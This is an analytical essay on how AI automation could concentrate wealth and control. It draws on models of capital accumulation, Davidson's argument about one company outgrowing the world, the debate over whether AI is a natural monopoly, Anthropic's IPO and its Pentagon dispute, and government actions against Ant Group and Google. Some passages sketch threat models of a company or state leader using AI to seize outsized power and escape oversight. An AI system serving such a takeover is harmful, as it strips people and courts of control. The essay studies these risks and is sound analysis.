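One person could come to own nearly all capital only by being more patient, or earning higher returns, than every other large owner. Suppose everyone earns 30 percent interest a year, and someone who starts with 0.2 percent of all capital saves 90 percent of their income while everyone else saves 60 percent. That person would own half of all capital after about 85 years. But if other owners who together start with 1 percent of capital are just as patient, their capital will grow equally fast, and the first person's share can never exceed a sixth.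 The most extreme outcome therefore depends on how rare such patience is among the rich. If AI systems could manage any fortune according to fixed instructions, many owners could choose the same strategy.

Luck could narrow the group further. Trammell and Patel advise people who want to catch up with the richest to take unusually large risks, although most who try will go broke. If thousands of people did this with different investments, a few might become extremely rich. They would then have to become more cautious, because the same risks would eventually ruin them too.

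Control could also become more concentrated than ownership. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel point out that if large funds earn higher returns than small ones, people would gain by handing their capital to a few managers in exchange for a share of the returns. Those managers could then direct capital that millions of people own. Savers already do something similar when they buy index funds, though today's fund managers rarely use their votes to tell companies what to produce.

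## The leading AI companies: whether one could outgrow everyone else

In Trammell and Patel's forecast, some owners pull ahead because they save more or earn higher returns. A leader could also pull ahead if large economies grew faster than small ones. Tom Davidson makes this argument about countries in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) and considers in an appendix whether a single company could do the same. He thinks it probably couldn't, but finds the idea "surprisingly plausible". A company would need a monopoly on the best AI for months or years, and most of the evidence from 2026 points away from such a monopoly.

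### Growth that speeds up with size

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. If economies of 2 and 1 both grow by 3 percent a year, they reach 7.6 and 3.8 after 45 years, and the larger is still twice as big.

Full automation could change this, because a country could invest its output in more machine workers, which would produce more output to invest. Davidson expects the growth rate to rise as this loop continues, though he notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

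To see what this would do to a lead, suppose that each economy adds 1 percent of the square of its output every year. The economy of 2 starts out growing at 2 percent a year and the economy of 1 at 1 percent. Both rates rise as the economies get bigger, and output after *t* years is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* is 0.01.

| Years | Leader | Follower | Leader's share of the total |
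|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 92% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 98% |

The leader ends up with nearly everything without attacking anyone. Under the formula, its output becomes infinite in year 50, so growth would have to slow before then, and the size of the lead depends on when it slows. In this example, the leader is always 1 + *Y*/2 times as large as the follower, where *Y* is the leader's own output, whatever the value of *k*. If shortages stopped the leader's growth at an output of 10, it would be six times as large as the follower. The follower could then keep growing and catch up.

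### Why the argument is harder for a company

Countries that trade with one another grow like one larger economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so it could not outgrow the other three quarters if they traded among themselves. Davidson concludes that a leader would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. He thinks a lead in AI might raise the United States' share above half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

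A company starts with much less output. In the equation, the growth rate is *k* times output, so a company with a thousandth of everyone else's output would need a *k* a thousand times as high just to match their growth rate. Because growth rates rise with output, a company could outgrow the rest of the world only with much better technology.

Scarce inputs are also a bigger problem for a company than for a country. No country makes every part of an advanced computer chip, but Davidson thinks a country with more than half of world output could do without foreign trade. If ending trade cut everyone's output by two thirds, the country would keep its lead, and fast growth would soon make up the loss. An AI developer has to buy chips, electricity, land and construction from others, and without them it would have nothing to run its models on. Whoever sold the scarcest input could raise its price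 and take much of the developer's gain.

Davidson is least sure about the spread of technology. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover. He thinks OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that it did better when it used more computing power to answer. Customers can also train their own models on the answers they buy. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. A company could stop selling more easily, because one management decides what to sell, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

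Selling also moves production elsewhere. In one of Davidson's examples, American AI systems teach workers in German factories to build robots, so the new robots start out in Germany. The factory owners may keep most of the gain if several AI developers compete for this business, but a developer without rivals could keep most of it.

Members of a coalition that tried to outgrow everyone else would have to worry about being left behind themselves. If 51 of 100 equal partners left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. The partners might foresee this and never start. A company with one controlling owner avoids this problem.

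A leader could make a temporary lead permanent by capturing resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a leader that captured most of the rest would be very hard to catch. But Davidson doesn't know whether an actor with 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of the resources in space. SpaceX, which owns rockets and an AI developer, may be the company best placed to try, though it needs the American government's permission to launch.

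### What one company would have to do

In Davidson's appendix, a company first gets a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its own research before anyone else. It could protect its lead by buying most of the world's AI computing capacity, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality, but few factories, robots or power stations.

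The company would next have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of it, so even spending $1 trillion a year would achieve little. The company would have to build machines that build more machines. If it began with $1 trillion of such machines and they doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

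The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AI could do all human work. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to about $1.7 trillion in nine months, or 0.4 percent of what everyone else has. He later added that the company might have far more capable AI by then, which would make faster doubling more plausible. Even so, mines, chip plants and power lines would have to multiply as fast as the robots.

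The company would also have to do all this without government intervention, even though governments would have strong security reasons to stop it. The Pentagon has already acted against Anthropic, which is tiny compared with such a company.

### Leads from automated research

The monopoly in the first stage could begin with a small lead. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer with better models uses them to improve its next ones faster. If further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly, the developer's lead keeps growing.

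Suppose one developer is six months behind another, and automating research makes progress ten times as fast. By the time the follower automates its own research, the leader has made what would once have been five years of progress. The follower is still only six months behind in time, and would catch up if progress then reached a limit. Until then, the leader would have an enormous advantage, which it might use to buy up computing capacity.

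A tenfold acceleration may be too much to expect. AI researchers need chips for their experiments, and a thousand copies won't necessarily make discoveries ten times as fast as a hundred. Rivals also use AI in their research, so the leader gains an advantage only if rivals automate later or less well. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research work in August 2026, which is far from full automation but up from under 1 percent six months earlier.

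Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could weaken the loop by requiring developers to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools. They add that safety concerns could limit both measures, since some capabilities may be too dangerous to spread widely.

### What Anthropic earns and owes

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and sold shares to the public in November, so outsiders can now compare its finances with the world economy. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At that pace, its annual revenue would equal about 0.05 percent of world output. Its value added must be smaller, because it buys so much computing from others.

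Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was 13 times that of the same period a year earlier. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that quarter-over-quarter revenue growth fell to about 47 percent, from about 144 percent. Because the growth rate has just fallen by two thirds, it is a poor basis for a long-term forecast. If it did stay at 47 percent a quarter, Anthropic's annual revenue would equal half of today's world output in about four and a half years.

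The company is also not yet profitable. It lost $23.3 billion in the quarter, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes. Its operating loss, which excludes the charge, was $567 million.

Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure. That total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in other computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The $895.4 billion is close to the $1 trillion of physical capital in Davidson's example and equals about 0.7 percent of annual world output. But the spending is spread over years, and much of it will pay for equipment that other companies own.

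The commitments make Anthropic dependent on further growth. The $70 billion due within 12 months is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace, and the full $895.4 billion is about 13 years of revenue at that pace. Investors can cover the difference for a while. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales after fees and expenses.

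### Who owns the computing capacity

Some of the investors are also Anthropic's suppliers. Broadcom supplies the company with computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it. Zinner notes that Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. Google bought about $10 billion, which halved the $20 billion of further financing that Anthropic could request from it. Google also develops its own Gemini models, so it is financing a competitor and will share in any profits that competitor makes.

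Fewer companies supply chips and computing than develop AI models. Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, according to an early 2024 estimate in Korinek and Vipra. Google designs its own AI chips, and Amazon and Microsoft have been developing theirs. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, agree that chips and cloud services look substantially more concentrated than AI models, although AMD, Intel and Google are trying to take business from Nvidia.

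LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes the danger that a cloud company that also develops models could favour them over its customers' models. Such a company might charge rival developers more or make them wait for new chips. If any company outgrows the others, it is therefore more likely to be one that owns its chips and data centres, such as Google, than one that rents them.

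### Falling prices and open-weight models

A monopoly on the best AI is worth less if rivals soon offer something similar at a fraction of the price. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Some prices have fallen much faster, such as the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test, which fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

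Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are one reason developers can't charge high prices for long. In the June 2026 conversation with Patel, Imas discussed a world in which these models stay six to nine months behind the best ones. Everyone would then have full AGI within months of the first developer. Even that delay matters when progress is fast. At the pace METR measured, open-weight models six months behind can handle software tasks only about a third as long as those the leading models can handle.

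The lag also covers only released models. A company that kept its best model for its own research would be further ahead than outsiders could tell, and rivals couldn't train on the model's answers. The feedback loop would be most dangerous then.

Anthropic's 13-fold revenue growth suggests that customers still pay for the newest models even when older ones are cheap. Prices for any one capability fall quickly, but a developer that keeps adding new capabilities always has something scarce to sell. Falling prices therefore put more pressure on companies that stop improving than on the leader.

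### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, this means *C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂). Railways are the usual example, because a second track between two towns costs as much as the first but carries passengers who could have used the first.

Developing AI has a similar cost structure. Training a model is expensive, but answering one more request is cheap. A single model can also write code, plan holidays and check contracts. Korinek and Vipra report that the computing power used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years, and spending on it about threefold a year. As these fixed costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer firms.

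Korinek and Vipra also compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies competed fiercely and lost money for years, until one or a few dominated each market and began to earn monopoly profits. Today's competition between AI developers is therefore weak evidence about how the market will end up. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes parts of the AI supply chain as already monopolistic or oligopolistic, and proposes remedies such as price regulation, public funding for competitors and a public option.

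Goldstein and Salib answer that training costs are small compared with the market. They cite guesses that training GPT-5 might cost $1 billion, while answering ChatGPT users' requests for a year costs perhaps $5 billion and brings in more than $10 billion. One firm would spend $6 billion in total, and two firms that each trained such a model and split the customers would spend $7 billion between them. This is still strictly a natural monopoly, but the saving from having one firm is so small that two could easily survive. If training cost $20 billion and nothing else changed, one firm would spend $25 billion and two would spend $45 billion, more than all the customers paid.

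The disagreement is therefore largely about whether training costs will grow faster than sales. Korinek and Vipra say this is unclear. Anthropic's sales have recently grown much faster than the threefold annual rise in training spending. This supports Goldstein and Salib's view, but the evidence is limited because it comes from one company's best year.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that followers don't have to pay what the leader paid. Better methods halve the cost of training a given model about every eight months. Capability rises slowly with computing power, so a model nearly as good as the leader's costs far less. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a much better model whose training cost just over $5 million. Critics object that this figure leaves out the cost of the research behind the model, but anyone who copies the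 published method can skip much of that research.

User data could also protect a leader, because a popular product gives its developer more data for improving it. Both papers consider this less important for AI than for social media. Developers now improve their models largely through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts difficult problems with answers that a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. Good problems matter more for this than having many users. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could become important again for physical trades, for example if a model learned an electrician's job by watching and instructing people.

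The history of the industry so far supports Goldstein and Salib. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the invention behind today's language models, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. OpenAI had a clear lead in September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. These leads did not last long, though no leading company had automated its research.

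Competition would limit AI companies' profits more than their size. Goldstein and Salib imagine that by 2045 world output has grown 10 percent a year to $672 trillion. (Growth at that rate from their starting figure of $110 trillion would give about $740 trillion.) Four AI companies have revenue of $10 trillion each, but competition keeps their profit margins at 1 percent, so each earns only $100 billion. AI might then reduce wealth inequality, because most of the gains would go to customers.

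Each of these companies would still have revenue equal to about 1.5 percent of world output, two and a half times Amazon's share today. With such thin margins, most of that revenue would go to suppliers of energy and computing. If one supplier dominated that market, it could take much of the profit AI companies had lost to competition.

### Electricity or social media

In the conversation with Patel, Imas contrasted electricity and social media to show two ways the gains from a technology can be shared. Everyone in New York uses electricity from Con Edison, which has a local monopoly, but hardly anyone thinks of the company as powerful. Most of the benefit went to the people and businesses that used electricity. Social media also spread everywhere, but the profits went to the platforms.

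If AI turns out like electricity, a café chain or a carmaker that uses it well could earn more than the company that supplies it, and someone who owned shares in many ordinary companies would benefit. If AI turns out like social media, an investor would have to own shares in the few companies that sell AI to benefit.

The comparison with electricity leaves out government regulation. A state regulator has to approve Con Edison's prices. AI developers face no such control, and Goldstein and Salib oppose it because nobody, inside or outside government, can forecast well how AI will develop. They think the only way to find out which approach works is to let many companies make large bets. Without price regulation, AI users would have to rely on being able to switch suppliers. Switching looks easier than with social media, because a person who changes chatbots doesn't lose touch with friends.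 But it gets harder once a business has built its records and procedures around one company's agents.

OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026), a policy paper addressed to G20 ministers, compares AI to electricity. OpenAI has an interest in this comparison because it makes the company look less like a future monopolist. But OpenAI also concedes that established firms could capture most of the gains through their data, capital, computing and customers. It reports that, among its business customers, firms in the top tenth of AI use now generate 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as the median firm, up from 2.6 times in January. So even if AI developers earn little, the gains may go mainly to large companies that already know how to use AI.

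Patel hopes that AI will become an ordinary commodity, which would spread its benefits and leave no single company for a government to threaten. But Trammell pointed out that developers in a close race, unlike one with a large lead, can't slow down to make their systems safer. He suggested that if the leader were a public company with widely held shares, its profits could still reach many people. That wouldn't necessarily spread control, though, because shareholders in such companies often have few votes.

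### Who controls the AI companies

Anthropic's listing shows that control of a company can be largely separate from a claim on its profits. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company created five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public. Public investors get one vote per share. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) explains that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six other co-founders belong to Founder LLC, whose single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes. The seven can therefore outvote everyone else on general shareholder matters, however few shares they own.

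However, a separate trust elects most of Anthropic's board, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Since a board normally appoints and dismisses the chief executive, the trust may be able to remove Amodei even if all seven founders object. Musk faces no such check at SpaceX. But the trust's power depends on whether its trustees know enough about the company to judge its managers and are willing to oppose them.

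As at Meta, founders hold much of the power at Google's parent, Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long had about half the votes. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for computing. When it restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors.

Whoever controls an AI company doesn't control everything its customers do with AI. A café owner who uses Claude still decides what to sell. But an AI company sets prices, forbids certain uses and decides who gets new models first. For example, OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which Korinek and Vipra say put those companies' competitors at a disadvantage. Customers can resist such decisions only as long as another developer offers something comparable.

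Employees have also limited the power of those in charge. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal power to do this, but nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. A chief executive who tried to misuse the company's models might face a similar revolt. But if AI systems did most of the research, there would be fewer employees to notice the misuse, and the company could carry on if they left.

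## Ant Group, Google and Anthropic: how governments have acted against powerful companies

A founder with most of the votes can ignore other shareholders, but not a government. Chinese regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin, and its founder, Jack Ma, later gave up control. The US government has spent six years in court trying to reduce Google's dominance of internet search. In 2026 the Pentagon cut off Anthropic three days after giving it an ultimatum. Governments can restrain private owners today, but some writers expect automation to change whose interests governments serve when they do so.

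### Ant Group's cancelled share sale

Ant runs Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users. By mid-2020, consumers and small businesses owed roughly 2.1 trillion yuan ($300 billion) on loans Ant had arranged. Ant kept only about 2 percent of this lending on its own books. Banks and investors supplied the rest, so they would bear most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying.

Ant planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on November 5, 2020, at a valuation of more than $300 billion. The sale would have raised at least $34 billion, more than any previous stock market listing. On October 24, Ant's founder, Jack Ma, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality and that regulators were holding back innovation. On November 2, four regulators summoned Ma. The same day, officials published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30 percent of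 any loan they made jointly with a bank. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on November 3, and Ant then halted the Hong Kong sale. The Wall Street Journal reported that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had personally decided to stop the listing.

Ma owned about a tenth of Ant but controlled over 53 percent of its votes through partnerships with other executives. In January 2023 Ant announced that he and nine other shareholders would vote independently, which cut his share of the votes to 6.2 percent. He kept his shares, but they were worth much less. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant about $1 billion, and Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at $79 billion, about a quarter of its value in 2020.

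Regulators had a sound reason to intervene, since a lender that keeps 2 percent of the risk has little incentive to be careful. But they had known about Ant's lending for years and had approved the sale in October, so Ma's speech probably affected the timing. Ma never challenged the decision in court. He lost control of Ant but kept his stake, as Standard Oil's founder did when that company was broken up.

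### Google's search monopoly

The US Justice Department sued Google two weeks before Ant's planned listing. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google handled about 90 percent of American searches. In 2021 it had paid $26 billion, much of it to Apple, to be the default search engine on phones and browsers.

In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta refused the US government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, but let it keep paying for default placement. Shares in Google's parent company rose about 9 percent the next day.

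Competition from AI was one of Mehta's main reasons for restraint. Chatbots had hardly featured in the 2023 trial, but by 2025 millions of people were using them to look things up, and investors had given chatbot developers enough money to challenge Google. Mehta thought a court should be cautious about redesigning a market that was already changing. But he also extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini, because he didn't want Google to buy its chatbot the same advantage it had bought for search.

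Both sides appealed. Google argues that it won its customers by competing fairly, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the federal government wants the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. State governments also want to ban payments for default placement, arguing that Google can otherwise use profits from its illegal conduct to buy its future position, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The Justice Department and Google have asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

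In a separate case, another judge found that Google had illegally monopolised tools for digital advertising, but she too declined to break up the company, according to Vaheesan's *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026). Vaheesan, whose institute supported the government in both cases, thinks the remedies were far too weak for the offences. American antitrust agencies have failed in all three attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

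None of this has reduced Larry Page and Sergey Brin's voting power at Alphabet. If the appeals leave the remedies as they are, Google will have to compete a little harder, but Page and Brin will still control it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons and thought existing law had not anticipated the surveillance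 that AI made possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts because it might spy or sabotage. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Anthropic was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

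Anthropic refused. On February 27, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked many of the measures in March. On August 27 she ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no proper chance to respond. The government's only justification was a four-page memo written after two of the three measures it was meant to support. By the time of the August ruling, the government had also conceded that Anthropic had no secret access to Claude once the Pentagon was running it. Lin permanently barred the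 government from enforcing the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about the designation under the other law. In April it refused to suspend that designation while it heard the case, because it gave more weight to the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought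 the law was about hostile states that might sabotage a product and did not cover a contractor openly enforcing its own terms, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on November 20. For now the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own purchases, but the wider bans are void.

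The lost $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, which earns that much in little more than a day at its third-quarter pace. The ban on business with defence contractors could have done far more damage, and the company estimates its losses in the billions, but its revenue kept growing quickly.

The US government went further on June 12, 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without giving details of its security concern (Reuters, 2026, *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access To Its Most Advanced AI Models*). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). They had been on sale for three days. The company called the action disproportionate (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). An agreement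 later that month let the models return, according to TechSpot. If a government can take a developer's best products off the market in a day, it can restrain even a company with a large technical lead, as long as the company still obeys.

### Speed and legality

The fastest actions were also those that courts had least chance to examine beforehand.

| | Time to first effect | Role of the courts | What the founders lost |
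|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | 10 days from Ma's speech | None | Voting control |
| Google search | Almost 5 years from the lawsuit | Trial before any remedy | No votes |
| Anthropic (Pentagon) | 3 days from the ultimatum | Review afterwards, with conflicting rulings | No votes |

Only China's government took control of a company away from its founder, Jack Ma of Ant Group. Ma had no realistic way to resist, which may be relevant, but American law can also remove a founder's control, as the Standard Oil case showed. Three cases are too few to show how often either system would act.

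A lawsuit like Google's would be far too slow to restrain a company that was growing explosively. In Davidson's most extreme example, a company has more physical capital than the rest of the world after nine months, when a lawsuit filed on the first day would hardly have begun. A government would have to use emergency powers like those the US government used against Anthropic, but it can also use such powers against a company that has merely annoyed it. Anthropic argues that the September ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

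A legislature could reduce this danger by setting in advance the conditions under which a regulator may act quickly, such as a level of market share or computing capacity, with a court hearing soon afterwards. It would have to pass the law before any company reached that level, because by then the company might be able to block it.

### Does political power rest on labour?

Governments need their citizens' work and taxes, as 80,000 Hours points out, and they also need soldiers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this dependence has kept states roughly in line with what people want, even where voting has not. A regime that depended on its people would eventually collapse if it failed to meet their basic needs. Taxes on AI profits could end that dependence. AI companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which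 would make them even richer.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar problem the "intelligence curse" in their 2025 essay series of that name. They compare it to the resource curse, in which governments that live on oil revenue neglect schools and ordinary businesses because they don't rely on taxes. If AI did the work, governments and companies would gain as little from investing in people as some oil states do now.

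The comparison also suggests that countries with strong institutions before full automation may have a better chance of keeping them afterwards. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and its citizens have kept control of the money. But Norway's government still needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it hasn't been through the change that Drago and Laine fear.

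Trammell and Patel dispute the idea that people have power only if production depends on them. They accept that democracy may have spread because industry gave economic power to workers who could organise. But they argue that power can also come from the ability to destroy, which AI may spread widely, for example by making it easier to engineer a virus. They compare workers' loss of leverage to the decline of physical labour, which used to keep people fit. When work became less physical, people started going to the gym. Societies could likewise deliberately preserve people's power once the economy no longer produced it as a by-product.

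Leverage based on the ability to cause destruction would be dangerous to rely on. If 100 million people could each cause a disaster, and one in ten million chose to do so each year, there would be ten disasters a year. Trammell and Patel hope that people would have enough power to demand a say but not enough to bring down the world. It's hard to see how anyone could keep people's power within that range. A government with good surveillance and a robotic army might also remove this leverage, and Trammell and Patel acknowledge that such an army would make revolts much easier to suppress.

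Their other answer, keeping capital widely owned, is more practical. It requires a government still willing to redistribute, so citizens would have to secure wide ownership while the state still needed them.

Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, automation might not stop governments from restraining companies. China's leaders don't face competitive elections, and they acted against Ma faster than American courts acted against Google. Automation would first weaken citizens' control over the state. The state might still break up or seize a company, but for its own purposes.

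### Would property rights protect owners?

If a state no longer needed its citizens, it might not need private owners either. Someone who legally owned a billion robots would depend on courts and police to enforce that ownership, or on the robots to obey. Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies have seized property and revoked basic rights within a few years, which supports Thompson's doubt that today's property rules would last.

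In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post about robots, the economist Robin Hanson gave a reason why powerful AI systems, or their owners, might respect the property of people who could no longer defend themselves. People today don't rob retirees, even though retirees produce little, partly because doing so would undermine the laws that protect everyone else. Powerful AI systems, or their owners, would also need rules for dealing with one another, and might hesitate to weaken those rules by robbing people.

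This argument is weaker if a state can take property or control from one owner without alarming the others. After Ma lost control of Ant, Chinese business owners became more cautious, but most property in China stayed secure. An American government could likewise punish a single AI developer and leave everyone else's shares alone. General respect for property would then protect ordinary savers better than the largest owners, who are the most valuable targets and the most obvious threat to those in power.

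Owners who understood the risk of confiscation would have a strong reason to seek political power as well as wealth. They could finance candidates, make the government depend on their systems or move assets to a friendlier country. The risk could therefore limit one person's economic control, or push that person to try to take over the state.

### The state as the concentrated actor

Governments already direct more production than any company. The US federal government spent about $7 trillion in 2025, equal to 6 percent of world output. Nearly three quarters of this went to interest and benefits such as pensions, which recipients spend as they like. Congress sets the rest each year, an amount equal to about 1.6 percent of world output and roughly ten times Amazon's wages and profit combined. In China, state-owned companies produced 23 to 28 percent of GDP in 2017, according to a World Bank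 estimate. If that share still holds, they produce 4 to 5 percent of world output.

Taking a company away from a powerful owner may therefore concentrate control further. In 2003 Russia arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, its richest man and the head of the oil company Yukos, and state-owned Rosneft ended up with most of Yukos's assets. Trammell and Patel mention an extreme version, in which the state owns all capital, earns the higher returns of a very large fund and shares the income equally. But citizens would receive that income only as long as whoever ran the state allowed it, and they would have no capital of their own to fall back on.

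No president or party leader personally directs all this production, because directing it takes millions of officials, each with limited attention and their own aims. AI agents could make a head of government less dependent on other people, as they might for the owner of a company. A head of government would also start with an army, a tax system and the legal power to seize assets, which no founder has. One person may therefore be able to gain control of a large share of output more easily through a state than through a business.

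### Officials who can refuse

Each government action depended on people to carry it out. In China, regulators and exchange staff did so quickly. In the United States, courts could intervene by instructing the same people. Lin's March injunction barred the government from issuing "any guidance, directive, communication, or instruction" to officials or contractors to put Trump's order into effect (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The order to stop using Claude was also hard to carry out. The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and in September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that about 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved to other suppliers, as Constantin reports.

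Former military leaders and 149 former judges sought to file arguments in the Washington case, as did employees of OpenAI and Google, which competed for the same contracts. If AI systems replaced most officials, soldiers and developers, fewer people could object to an order or delay it. An injunction would restrain an automated agency only if the agency's AI systems were designed to obey courts over their own superiors.

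The dispute over Claude was partly about who may refuse what the military asks. A soldier can decline an illegal order, but Anthropic's two restrictions would have applied to every copy of its model in military use. In practice they were only promises in a contract, and Lin found that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. Hegseth still objected to a supplier having a veto, and in June a presidential memo required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling or changing models that the military relied on.

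The objection has some merit, because a veto for AI developers would give a few founders power over an army. But without one, a defence secretary with machines that follow orders would face fewer refusals than any predecessor. Congress could pass a law that sets out what military AI may do and applies to every supplier. It would also have to give courts or independent inspectors access to the systems, because they couldn't enforce limits on systems they weren't allowed to examine.

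## California's billionaire tax and South Korea's inheritance tax: limiting fortunes by law

A government can also limit fortunes through taxes that apply to every rich person. In November 2026 California's voters rejected a one-time tax on billionaires' wealth and approved a ban on similar taxes. South Korea collected about $8 billion on the estate of Samsung's late chairman, Lee Kun-hee, but his family still controls the group. Trammell and Patel think that under full automation, taxing capital would be almost the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme, but that it would slow growth more than it does today and be easier to escape.

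### California's Proposition 40

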